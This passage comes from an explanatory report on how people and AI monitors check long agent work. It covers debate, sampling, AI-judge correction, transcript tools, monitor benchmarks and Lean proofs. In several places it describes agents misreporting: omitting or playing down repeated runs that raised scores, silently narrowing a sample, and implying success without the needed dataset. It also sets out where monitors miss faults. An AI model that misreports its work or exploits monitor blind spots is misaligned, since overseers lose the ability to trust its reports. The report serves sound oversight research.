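This protection also lets the estimator defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about many parts, if the conclusion needs all of them. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore covers only arguments with a low ρ. False arguments lose on average even when ρ is high, so the method errs on the side of rejecting good work. It can reject correct mathematical proofs, because every step in them has to hold, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs with Lean instead. The estimator must also judge how likely the parts are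 to be true or false together, and 20 parts have over a million possible combinations of true and false, so each split can have only a few parts. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors corrected by changing the definition of stability.

Li and colleagues, including the same three researchers, then found a simpler method with a stronger guarantee. It holds for each question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The first system splits its claim into parts. Its opponent can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, which wins the debate at once, or pick a part at random for further debate. In the two-thirds example, if the overall claim is false, a supporting paper picked at random has at least a one in four chance of being a false one. If that part needs splitting again in the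 same way, the chance falls to one in 16, and after a third split to one in 64, so the debate may have to run many times.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better than theirs if it can ask people for judgements but cannot see how they reach them. If an argument needs every step to be right, finding a hidden mistake therefore takes about as many checks as there are steps. The practical advice is to ask an AI agent for an argument that still holds if a few steps are wrong, although some true conclusions may have no such argument.

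These results are theorems about idealised debaters. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of methods for making AI agents reliable, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank the main oversight methods for agents in real use.

### Faults between the parts

Someone who sees only one part of a long work can't detect some mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is asking her to dance, but Wu and colleagues' model was given only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. They also point to details that seem minor until the end of a mystery novel, and to feelings such as love or resentment that build up through small hints. Each hint may be too slight to include in a chapter summary, so an important theme can be left out of the book summary.

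The bus report could have the same problem if its cost chapter assumed that buses stop at nine in the evening, while its passenger forecast included people travelling until midnight. Either assumption is reasonable, and a reviewer who read only one chapter would accept it. But the report would then include the late passengers and leave out the cost of running buses for them. Checking parts separately can also miss omissions, as with the misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's training-method test.

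A reviewer can add questions about how the parts fit together, but can't check every combination, since sixty decisions make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. Choosing the few that matter requires some understanding of the whole report, which decomposition was supposed to make unnecessary. Wu and colleagues gave their model summaries of earlier passages as context, and suggest that models could learn better ways to split a task. They doubt this would fully solve the problem of scattered details.

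The models in this experiment could take in only about 1,500 words, but newer models can read a whole book at once. An AI reviewer could therefore read the full bus report and point out that the two chapters use different closing times. A person could confirm this in a minute by comparing two pages. But if the AI reviewer misses a conflict, the person checking its list has no reason to look for it.

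### Parts that still need judgement

Splitting a hard question into smaller ones does not guarantee that the smaller ones will have clear answers. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from AI safety research, where a reviewer has to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about this, and although it is only a small part of a safety assessment, a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. They think splitting a question is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the original, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in the research they care about.

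Most of the theory assumes that a human judge answers each small question correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for two kinds of error. A check may pass a false claim, or the person may carry out the check wrongly. The paper's guarantees still apply if someone can measure how often each error happens. But both error rates are meaningful only when the claim is either true or false. They don't apply when two planners understand the bus report equally well but disagree about whether 400 or 800 metres is a reasonable walk to a stop.

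Grading an agent's work one step at a time has a similar limit. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where individual steps often have checkable answers. Open-ended work often has no such answers.

The reviewer also needs judgement to put the parts back together. In the public transport example, Christiano and colleagues say this involves value judgements, such as how to compare different benefits and which risks to accept. One of their smallest subquestions is about how much to value the present over the future. They hope the model will learn these values from the person who combines the answers. If council members disagree, somebody first has to decide whose values the model should learn.

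Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that everyone agrees on the combining rule before the debate starts. This is realistic for a calculation, where the rule is part of the mathematics. The bus report has no agreed rule, because council members may weigh ridership and coverage differently. Having several reviewers vote on each part still leaves a rule to choose, because the majority's verdicts on the parts can conflict with its verdict on the whole.

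### Counting the same evidence more than once

Combining the parts can also go wrong even when everyone shares the same values. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds on a conclusion and reads ten studies, each of which would double the odds on its own. The combined odds depend on how much evidence the studies share, though the individual studies may be equally sound in every case. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten rest on the same evidence, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%. If they fall into three independent groups, with the studies in each group resting on the same evidence, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%.

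Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is not secretly working against its developers, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. A reviewer who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident. Suppose that, after reading them, the reviewer still sees a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless and return the odds to even. The chance that the conclusion is false is then about 5%, rather than the 0.1% found by multiplying as if the papers were independent.

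AI agents may make this problem worse. Copies of the same model share their training and are likely to make similar mistakes. They can also produce far more studies than a human team. Human reviewers also share biases. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them appear to be, so comparing them in pairs may not be enough.

They argue that existing oversight methods do not handle these connections well. Prover-estimator debate partly handles them, since the estimator has to consider how the parts of each claim fit together. The limit of ρ × ε also allows for errors that occur together, but it depends on a realistic value of ε. If an assumption shared by all the papers has a 10% chance of being false, then ε is at least 10%, and even a two-thirds majority could be wrong up to 40% of the time.

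Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that show which pieces of evidence depend on each other, might help. Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, have proposed using them. An agent could also select a few key studies so that the reviewer has fewer connections to consider, but the reviewer would then have to trust the agent's selection.

In the bus report, ten separate analyses might all favour Plan A because they use the same forecast of population growth in the city centre. Someone who checked them one at a time would find ten correct calculations. A more useful check would be to change the forecast and count how many of the ten results change.

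## How much can a reviewer learn from a sample?

Checking all 400 factual claims in the bus report would take 40 hours at six minutes each, while checking 60 would take six hours. If the reviewer picks the 60 at random, so that every claim has the same chance of selection, they can use simple formulas to calculate the chance of catching an error and to draw conclusions about the other 340 from the result. The formulas don't work if the reviewer takes the first 60 claims or the ones that look interesting, because those may be more or less accurate than the rest.

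### The chance of finding an error

Suppose 8 of the 400 claims are false, and the reviewer always recognises a false claim when checking it. The sample misses all eight only if they all fall among the 340 unchecked claims. The chance of this is 340/400 for the first false claim. If the sample misses that one, 339 of the remaining 399 places are unchecked, so the chance for the next is 339/399, and so on:

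340/400 × 339/399 × … × 333/393 ≈ 0.27

The reviewer therefore has about a 73% chance of finding at least one false claim. For a sample of n claims from a report with N claims, k of them false:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Reviewers also overlook errors in claims they do check. If the reviewer notices a false claim with probability s, then to a close approximation:

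chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − s × n/N)ᵏ

With s = 0.7, the chance falls from 73% to 59%. Auditors call this problem nonsampling risk. It can make a procedure ineffective even when the auditor examines every item, according to *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors.

The odds are much worse if the recommendation depends on a single false claim. A random sample of 60 of the 400 claims has a 15% chance of including it, and a reviewer who misses three in ten of the errors they check has a 10.5% chance of finding it. Even a reviewer who never misses an error would have to check 380 of the claims to have a 95% chance of finding it.

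### What a clean sample shows

If a reviewer checks 60 claims and finds no errors, some of the unchecked claims may still be false. Suppose a share p of all claims is false. The chance that n randomly chosen claims are all true is about (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So after n checks without an error, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three".

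For 60 checks, the limit is 5%, so up to about 20 of the 400 claims could be false. If the reviewer notices only 70% of errors, the 60 checks count as 42 and the limit rises to about 7%, or 29 claims.

This limit depends on how many claims the reviewer checks and barely on the length of the report. If sixty checks find no errors, the reviewer can put the error rate below 5% even for a report with 40,000 claims. But if that report contains one decisive false claim, the chance that the sixty checks include it is only 0.15%. Sampling therefore suits long work when the reviewer wants to know the overall error rate, but not when a single error matters.

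The PCAOB uses the same numbers in an example about whether a company's staff follow a prescribed procedure. If the auditor can tolerate failures in 5% of cases and finds none in 60, the risk that the true rate is higher may be acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more, they may conclude that the risk is too high. Two failures in 60 is only 3.3%, but if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer failures about 42% of the time.

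### Accepting or rejecting the whole report

Manufacturers and their customers face a similar decision when a batch of parts arrives. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks some of the parts and accepts the whole batch if the number of defects is within a fixed limit. According to a textbook from SQC Online, the method is still widespread across industries, often because companies have to follow a published sampling standard.

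The limit has to balance two mistakes. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the customary targets as rejecting one good batch in 20 and accepting one bad batch in 10. For the bus report, suppose the city considers the report good if 4 of its 400 claims are false and bad if 20 are.

| Claims checked | Errors allowed | Chance of accepting the good report | Chance of accepting the bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
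| 60 | 0 | 52% | 4% |
| 60 | 1 | 89% | 17% |
| 100 | 2 | 95% | 9% |

A reviewer who rejects a report at the first error would reject the good report almost half the time, but allowing one error lets through too many bad reports. Checking 100 claims and allowing two errors meets both targets and takes ten hours.

Inspectors can often save time by deciding in stages. An ASTM standard includes double sampling, which allows a second sample before the final decision. A reviewer could stop after the first sample if it is clearly good or clearly bad, and continue only if the result is in between. The stopping rule has to be in place before the checking starts. Otherwise, a reviewer who wants to accept the report can keep sampling until the result looks good enough.

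### Checking some claims more often than others

A reviewer who knows which claims matter most can use the same six hours better. Suppose 40 of the 400 claims feed directly into the comparison between Plan A and Plan B, and the other 360 are background. The reviewer could check all 40 and a random 20 of the rest. This is stratified sampling, which means dividing items into groups and sampling each separately. If the decisive false claim is among the 40, the chance of checking it rises from 15% to 100%.

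A reviewer who concentrates on the important claims learns less about the background claims. If all eight false claims are background claims, the chance of finding at least one falls from 73% to 37%. The reviewer also has to know which claims are important, which may require tracing the whole report's argument first.

The results also need weighting. Suppose the reviewer finds 6 false claims among the 40 important ones and 1 among the 20 sampled background claims. Dividing 7 by 60 gives an error rate of 12%, but this counts the important claims far too heavily. The reviewer checked only 20 of the 360 background claims, so each one checked stands for 18. The estimate is therefore 6 + 18 = 24 false claims out of 400, or 6%.

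The same idea works when every claim has its own chance of selection. In risk-weighted sampling, the reviewer might give a complicated forecast a 50% chance and a street name a 2% chance. Each false claim that the reviewer finds then counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated number of false claims = sum of 1 / (chance of selection), over the false claims found

A false claim with a 2% chance of selection counts as 50 if it is selected and as zero otherwise, so on average it counts as one. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many samples. A single estimate can still be far off, since selecting one such claim, such as a false street name, would add 50 to the total. The method also requires every claim to have some chance of selection. A reviewer who only checks claims that an AI system marks as uncertain learns nothing about errors in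 the confident ones.

Financial auditors combine these methods. Under the PCAOB's standard, they examine every item where they are unwilling to accept the risk of sampling, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself. They can divide the rest into similar groups and sample from each. They then use the errors in the sample to estimate the errors in the items they did not examine. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements totalling $3,000, which implies about $60,000 for the whole list. The auditor adds any errors from the group examined in full and compares the total with the largest error they would accept in the accounts.

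Auditors must also consider why each error happened. A mistyped number in the bus report may affect only one claim, but a claim based on an outdated census table suggests that every other claim from that table is also wrong. Checking those claims next is sensible, but the reviewer should keep them separate from the random sample because they are more likely than average to be false. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods for combining human and AI ratings also assume that earlier results do not influence which items people rate next.

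### Correcting an AI judge with a human sample

An AI judge can check all 400 claims in a few minutes, but it may be consistently too lenient or too strict. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, described how a small human sample can correct for this. People rate a random sample of the items that the judge has rated, and the average difference between their ratings and the judge's becomes the correction:

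corrected average = judge's average over all items + average of (human − judge) on the sample

Suppose the city wants to know how many of the 400 claims cite a source that supports them. The AI judge passes 320, or 80%. A person then checks a random 60 and passes 42 of them (70%). The judge had passed the same 42 and five more, for a total of 47 (78.3%). The corrected estimate is:

80% + (70% − 78.3%) = 71.7%

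This is about 287 claims. The person's own 70% would also have been a fair estimate, but a less precise one, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, compared with 6.5 for the corrected estimate. The corrected estimate is more precise because the person and the judge agreed on 55 claims. The person's verdicts vary a lot from claim to claim, but the difference between the person's verdict and the judge's is usually zero, so a small sample is enough to estimate the average difference well. Without the judge, the person would have had to check about 130 claims to get the same margin.

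The correction works even with a useless judge. If the judge passed every claim, its average would be 100% and the average difference would be −30 points, which gives 70%, the same figure the person found alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for yes-or-no verdicts, whatever the sizes of the two sets. A judge that makes many erratic mistakes could widen the margin of error, so a later version of the method gives the judge's ratings less weight when they predict the human ratings poorly.

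This formula for an average predates AI judges, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already knew it as the "difference estimator". Their paper extended the approach to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and to predictions from any machine-learning system.

### Tests on essays and translations

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows what can happen without the correction. Arawjo had six AI judges grade 860 student essays, on four topics, that trained raters had already graded. The judges' average grades showed what researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement with the human grades. A standard statistical test on the judges' grades found a clear difference in quality between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human grades for the full set showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

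On a five-point scale, the judges had graded essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and those on another 0.06 points too low. These biases hardly affect a measure of overall agreement, but with hundreds of essays they can create a false finding. After a correction based on 30 human-graded essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the corrected analysis with 300 different random samples and got a false finding in only 3.7% of them. Using the human grades alone avoided false findings equally well, so the benefit of keeping the judges was greater precision.

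How much precision they add depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's ratings and the human ones. For n human ratings and N items in total, the corrected result is about as precise as this number of human ratings alone:

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

With 30 human ratings, 300 items and ρ² = 0.4, the effective sample size is 47 human ratings. Even if the judge rated millions of items, it would rise only to 50. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each condition and a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. The human sample must also be separate from any examples used to tune the judge, because a judge tuned to agree with those 30 ratings will make smaller errors on them than on other items.

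The gains were smaller for machine translation, where quality is partly a matter of opinion. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, used six datasets in which people had rated every translation. They hid most of the human ratings and used the rest to estimate the quality difference between pairs of translation systems. When they relied only on an AI judge called GEMBA, their 95% intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. With the correction, this rose to nearly 95%.

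But on five of the datasets, even the best automatic metric would have reduced the number of human ratings needed by only about 9% to 19%. One reason is that the metrics were better at predicting the rating of a single translation than the difference in rating between two translations of the same text. A city that wants to know which of two AI agents writes better reports could have the same problem.

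In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were smaller still. The invented bus example saves more than half only because its judge agreed with the person on 92% of claims, while just 70% of the agent's claims passed. For work by the most capable models, a judge with that advantage may not exist.

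### Errors that no single claim contains

A reviewer who samples individual claims can miss conflicts between them, such as the different closing times in the bus report's cost chapter and passenger forecast. If each closing time appears in only one claim, the chance that a random sample of 60 claims includes both is about 2.2%, and the reviewer would still have to notice the conflict.

One remedy is to sample larger units. The PCAOB tells auditors that when several controls are needed to prevent an error, they should treat them as a single procedure. The reviewer of the bus report could similarly pick some of its main results at random and trace each one back through every calculation to the original data. This takes longer per item, but it can reveal an error that builds up over ten steps, each of which seems close enough.

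To find omissions, a reviewer needs a different list to sample from. Checking sales that a company has recorded cannot reveal sales that it left out, so the PCAOB suggests starting from shipping documents and looking for the matching entries. For the bus report, the reviewer could pick neighbourhoods at random from a city map and see whether the report covers them.

A corrected average also leaves individual errors in place. In the invented example, the city learns that about 113 of the 400 claims lack proper support, but the judge flagged only 80. The correction does not identify the claims the judge missed, and the recommendation may depend on one of them.

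### Deciding what counts as an error

Before counting errors, reviewers have to agree on what an error is. Suppose the person in the sourcing example accepts a newspaper's summary of the census, but a colleague insists on the census table itself. The colleague passes only 36 of the same 60 claims, and the corrected estimate becomes:

80% + (60% − 78.3%) = 61.7%

Each estimate is unbiased for the standard of the reviewer who rated the sample, because the correction moves the AI judge's average towards that standard. If each reviewer had rated a random half of the sample, the estimate would tend to fall near 67%, which matches neither reviewer's standard.

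Gao and colleagues leave disagreement between human raters out of their calculations. Arawjo averages the grades of two raters per essay, and says the method can work with raters who disagree but "cannot manufacture agreement where none exists". He recommends combining human and AI ratings only when people would agree substantially. In the sourcing example, a larger sample would narrow the margin around each reviewer's estimate without bringing the two estimates together. Even if both reviewers checked all 400 claims by hand, their results would probably still differ by about ten percentage points.

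## Which tools help a person inspect what an agent did?

Checking a sample of claims from the finished bus report may reveal little about how the agent arrived at them. Many of the agent's 60 analytical decisions may appear only in the transcript, the step-by-step record of its messages, commands and results. For example, the agent might discard every address with missing coordinates before counting the households near a stop. That takes one line of code but changes which households the count represents, and the report may not mention it.

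Transcripts can be far too long to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent generated almost 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words) when it attempted the tables question from the shadow evaluations. The agent delegated much of the work to subagents, which produced 89% of the tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 650 hours.

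In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents almost daily, and all of them had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another traced a suspicious result to a single wrong condition in the code, which had invalidated the whole experiment. A third complained that where five different decisions were possible, the agent silently picked one as "a matter of taste". The first two cases are errors, but in the third the user may just have preferred a different choice.

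### Tools for reading transcripts

Evaluators use tools such as Inspect Scout and Docent to search transcripts and find patterns in them with language models. Transect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on Inspect Scout and shows an agent's activities, token use and subagents on one timeline. Ordinary programs extract recorded facts, such as when a person messaged the agent. Language models label each stretch of work, and a reviewer can trace any label back to the transcript. For one 13-million-token run, the timeline showed mostly operational work and writing, with little sustained effort to generate hypotheses.

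Transect can repeat the labelling or compare labels from several models, but Pilditch and colleagues point out that consistent labels can still be wrong. Someone has to compare the labels with an expert's judgement to find out whether they are correct.

A few small trials have tested such tools on people. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about what agents had done. With the new interface they took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with a standard dashboard. One person scored only 50% with the dashboard, and without that score the dashboard average would be about 84%. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about agents' steps and errors. They got 95% right with a visual display and 76% with the coding agent's own logs.

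In both trials, people knew from the questions what to look for, which is easier than noticing a questionable choice that nobody has asked about. The five people in a preliminary study of *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) also knew what to look for, such as a command that an agent had repeated at least 20 times.

Suh and colleagues' tool, Atlas, makes such choices more visible by showing an agent's work as a tree that includes options the agent rejected or postponed. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding the agent's decisions, even though the ordinary log contained the same rejected options. One participant who kept using Atlas afterwards had concluded from the agent's summary that an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset.

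Suh and colleagues did not measure whether Atlas helped people catch more errors, and a preference for a tool is weak evidence that it does. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface made people faster and more confident without meaningfully improving their accuracy. How a record is organised also affects AI reviewers. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which tested AI auditors on research claims, concludes that a full record is not enough if the relevant evidence is hard to find.

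### Picking out the choices a user should check

An AI monitor can read the record first and tell the user which decisions to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "evidence graph" that organises the record for the monitor. A program first divides the record into pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph from the agent or a command with its result, and keeps the original text and location of each. It then groups the pieces that belong to one activity by their role: what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported. For code, the three roles are a condition, an operation and a result. Finally, the program groups related activities and links the groups. It builds the graph without a language model, so the same record always produces the same graph.

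In the bus example, one activity might contain the city's request for a household count, the script that discarded incomplete addresses, and the agent's message giving the total. Seeing the three together makes the discarded addresses easier to notice, but the monitor still has to judge whether they matter.

To test monitors, Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentMonBench. It has three parts, each with 100 examples from software engineering:

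- For omitted requirements, they deleted about five requirements from a program's description but left the code unchanged. The monitor has to find important behaviour that the description no longer covers, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- For silent changes, they altered five behaviours in a program in ways that its existing tests did not catch. One change accepted answers with a similar meaning where the description required an exact match.
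- For later objections, they took real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision behind it.

The table gives the scores of three monitors, first with the original material and then with the evidence graph. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Monitor | Omitted requirements | Silent changes | Later objections |
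|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 |

The score for omitted requirements combines precision P, the share of the monitor's findings that match a deleted requirement, with recall R, the share of deleted requirements that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

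In the test on deleted requirements, a monitor that reports ten findings and correctly identifies three of five deletions has a precision of 0.3, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.4. Partial matches count as half. The score for silent changes measures how much the lines of code that the monitor points to overlap with the lines that changed. For later objections, a monitor gets 1 for describing the same decision as the reference answer, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. Two AI judges graded the tests on deleted requirements and later objections.

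The graph helped most with locating changed code, but a monitor can find the right lines without being able to explain them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for explaining the silent changes was 0.598 both with and without the graph. Sun and colleagues also examined three monitors' failures on the later objections. In every case, the monitor already had the relevant evidence, so retrieving more of the record would not have been enough.

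False alarms matter too, because they take up the user's time. In a separate test on real sessions, half contained a decision that the user should have heard about. With the graph, GLM-5.3 raised an alarm in 54% of those sessions and in 16% of the others. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 94% and 84%, so its alarms would hardly help a user decide where to look.

All these scores are for AI monitors, and they do not show whether people review an agent's work better with the monitors' help. The records were also fairly short. The longest session had about 327,000 tokens, one-fortieth the length of the run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed. The third test also treats one user's objection as the right answer, when another user might have been happy with the same decision.

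The evidence from practical use consists of five cases. Sun and colleagues recreated publicly reported problems and ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on each, once with a review tool based on the graph and once without. In one case, a classifier scored higher after training on 80 extra examples, but 8 of them came from its test data. Codex recommended the higher-scoring version when it worked without the tool, but with the tool it traced the examples to their source and kept the original.

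In another case, the plan asked for the best setting of a classifier without specifying whether accuracy or recall mattered more. One setting had 70% accuracy and 100% recall, while the other had 80% accuracy and 33% recall. Codex on its own picked the more accurate setting and explained its assumption afterwards. With the tool, it asked the user first, and the user chose accuracy. A user who needed to catch every positive example might have chosen recall. Each case was run only once with the tool and once without, so chance could explain some of the differences.

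### Comparing several attempts at the same task

Running an agent several times can reveal choices that a single transcript does not show. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attempts at each task by the same model. On tasks from banking, law and consulting, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, that value still failed the benchmark's rubric 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. A majority vote would have discarded a correct answer in the remaining 27% of disputes.

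VeriHarness instead has the same model check the claims against the source files. One instance checks claims on which the attempts differ, and another looks for errors in claims they share. A third uses these findings to pick the best attempt and plan its revision. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the task is to find a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts give 100 million, from a draft report, and the other gives 120 million, from the final one. The first instance checks the version history and settles on 120 million. All three attempts give the figure in dollars, but the second instance finds that it should be in euros.

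Across five benchmarks, VeriHarness raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score by 6.2 points, from 47.2 for a single attempt to 53.4, and Claude Opus 4.8's by 6.4 points. Always picking the best of Gemini's ten attempts, without revising it, would have scored higher still, at 62.7.

Errors shared across attempts remain hard to catch. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, choosing among Claude's attempts gained 6.1 points where the answers differed but only 0.6 where they were the same. When VeriHarness missed a shared error, about 70% of the time it had checked a correct intermediate result and the mistake came in a later step. The method is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts cost about $40 before any checking.

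A city could likewise compare several attempts at its bus report to find the decisions that need attention. Suppose six of ten attempts count households within 800 metres of a stop and four count those within 400 metres. The city can't determine from the source files which distance is right. VeriHarness marks claims like this as unresolved and presents both readings where the format allows, whereas a majority vote would hide the choice. But if all ten attempts used 800 metres, comparing them would not reveal that there was a choice.

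### Judging work that looks finished

Some faults are hard to notice because the steps after them are done correctly. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a 115-step recording of someone designing a logo. The instructions asked for a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it correctly.

To collect faults like this, annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Lù and colleagues then swapped the instructions, so each recording showed a competently finished task that differed slightly from the one requested. After review, they had 523 successful and 850 unsuccessful items, with a median length of 121 steps. They tested eleven AI models as judges. Some received the whole recording at once, while others used tools to choose which screenshots and actions to inspect.

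The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successful work that a judge accepts and the share of unsuccessful work that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. On the 528 hardest items, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools, at 80.9%. It rejected 90.0% of the unsuccessful items but accepted only 71.8% of the successful ones. At those rates, if 80 of an agent's 100 tasks were successful, the judge would reject about 23 of those 80 and 18 of the 20 failures. More than half of the rejected work would be successful, so a person would need to recheck the rejections.

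Tools did not help every judge. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% without them, but Qwen 3.6 27B scored higher without them (77.6%) than with them (70.4%). Giving a model tools also meant running it in different software, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

The faults all came from swapped instructions, so the test leaves out common agent failures such as crashes and endless loops. Lù and colleagues also did not measure how often independent annotators agreed on the labels, and some labels may depend on how strictly a judge reads the instructions. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected one recording because the person had saved a copy of some code in the program's default folder instead of the one named in the instructions. The reference label was "successful", but a strict human reviewer might also have rejected the recording.

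### What a proof checker certifies

For mathematics and some software, a proof checker can do nearly all of the checking. In Lean, a small program called the kernel confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. This works even when the proof is too long for anyone to read, and whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A reviewer can also have Lean list the basic assumptions the proof relies on, which would reveal an extra assumption or an unproved step.

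A person still has to confirm that the formal claim matches what they meant. Suppose the city wants proof that its timetabling software never makes anyone wait more than 30 minutes, and an agent proves that every passenger who boards a bus waited 30 minutes or less. Even if the proof is correct, software that made buses skip every stop would also satisfy the claim, because nobody would board.

The reviewer needs to read the claim and every definition it depends on, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. Definitions can mislead because, for example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 minus 5 equals 0. If a formula uses them to subtract the buses a route has from the buses it needs, a route with two buses too many gets 0. That is fine for counting shortages, but adding up the results would not give the city's overall shortage or surplus. The reviewer can also try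 the definitions on a few simple cases, such as a timetable in which no bus stops.

Lean can only check claims that someone has stated formally. It could certify that Plan A minimises the average wait under a given model of the city, but people have to decide whether the average wait is the right thing to minimise and whether a certified proof is good mathematics.

### Making the output easier to check

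Most work has no formal proof, but its format can still make it easier to review. Hamel Husain, who advises companies on evaluating AI, argues in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell* (2026) that before building automatic evaluations, developers should design AI products so that users can check the results. He gives the example of an agent that answers questions about company data. A user asks for a product's net revenue last quarter, and the agent replies that it was $4.21 million. To check the figure, the user would have to redo the analysis.

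In Husain's improved version, the agent gives the same figure along with how it was calculated:

- Net revenue means gross sales minus returns and discounts, which matches the finance department's definition.
- The agent adapted an earlier analysis by a named colleague, and the user can open it.
- The total breaks down into four regions, with $1.74 million from the West, $1.16 million from the Central region, $0.89 million from the East and $0.42 million from abroad.
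- The figure of $0.7 million for returns is an estimate, because the quarter's returns are not yet in the database.
- The agent could not match 183 of the 12,480 customers between two databases, which leaves $61,540 of revenue without a confirmed customer.

The user can compare the regions with the previous quarter, rerun the database queries and ask the finance department about returns. Husain recommends a similar approach for a medical report of more than fifty pages. The product would first show the doctor the key facts and contradictions in the patient's records, with links to the pages, and then write the report only from what the doctor had reviewed.

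These are design sketches, and Husain reports no experiment comparing them. They also rely on the agent to list its own assumptions and doubts, and that list could be incomplete. In Epoch AI's training-method test, the agents left out or played down the repeated runs that had improved their scores. A reviewer could compare the list with the choices that a separate monitor finds in the transcript.

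On the first page of the bus report, the agent could list each decision that affects the recommendation, its alternatives, and how they would change the result. The entry for walking distance would show how many neighbourhoods each plan serves at 400 metres and at 800 metres. A council member could then see in a minute whether the distance changes which plan ranks first, without reading the transcript or deciding which distance is right.

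## Does assistance make human reviewers more accurate?

Tools for inspecting an agent's work are worth having only if they help people judge the work better. To test this, researchers need to know the right answers so they can score people's judgements. They usually give non-experts questions that experts can answer, along with help from an AI system that knows more than the non-experts but often makes mistakes. The experts take no part until the end, when researchers use their answers to score the non-experts. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed this design in 2021. Researchers call it sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between that of the two groups. The non-experts stand in for people who may one day have to review AI systems that outperform every expert.

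### Answering questions with a chatbot

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested a simplified version, with published answer keys in place of experts. Some of their multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in specialised subjects. Others were about stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question so that nobody could read the whole story. Participants could question an AI model however they liked.

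| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

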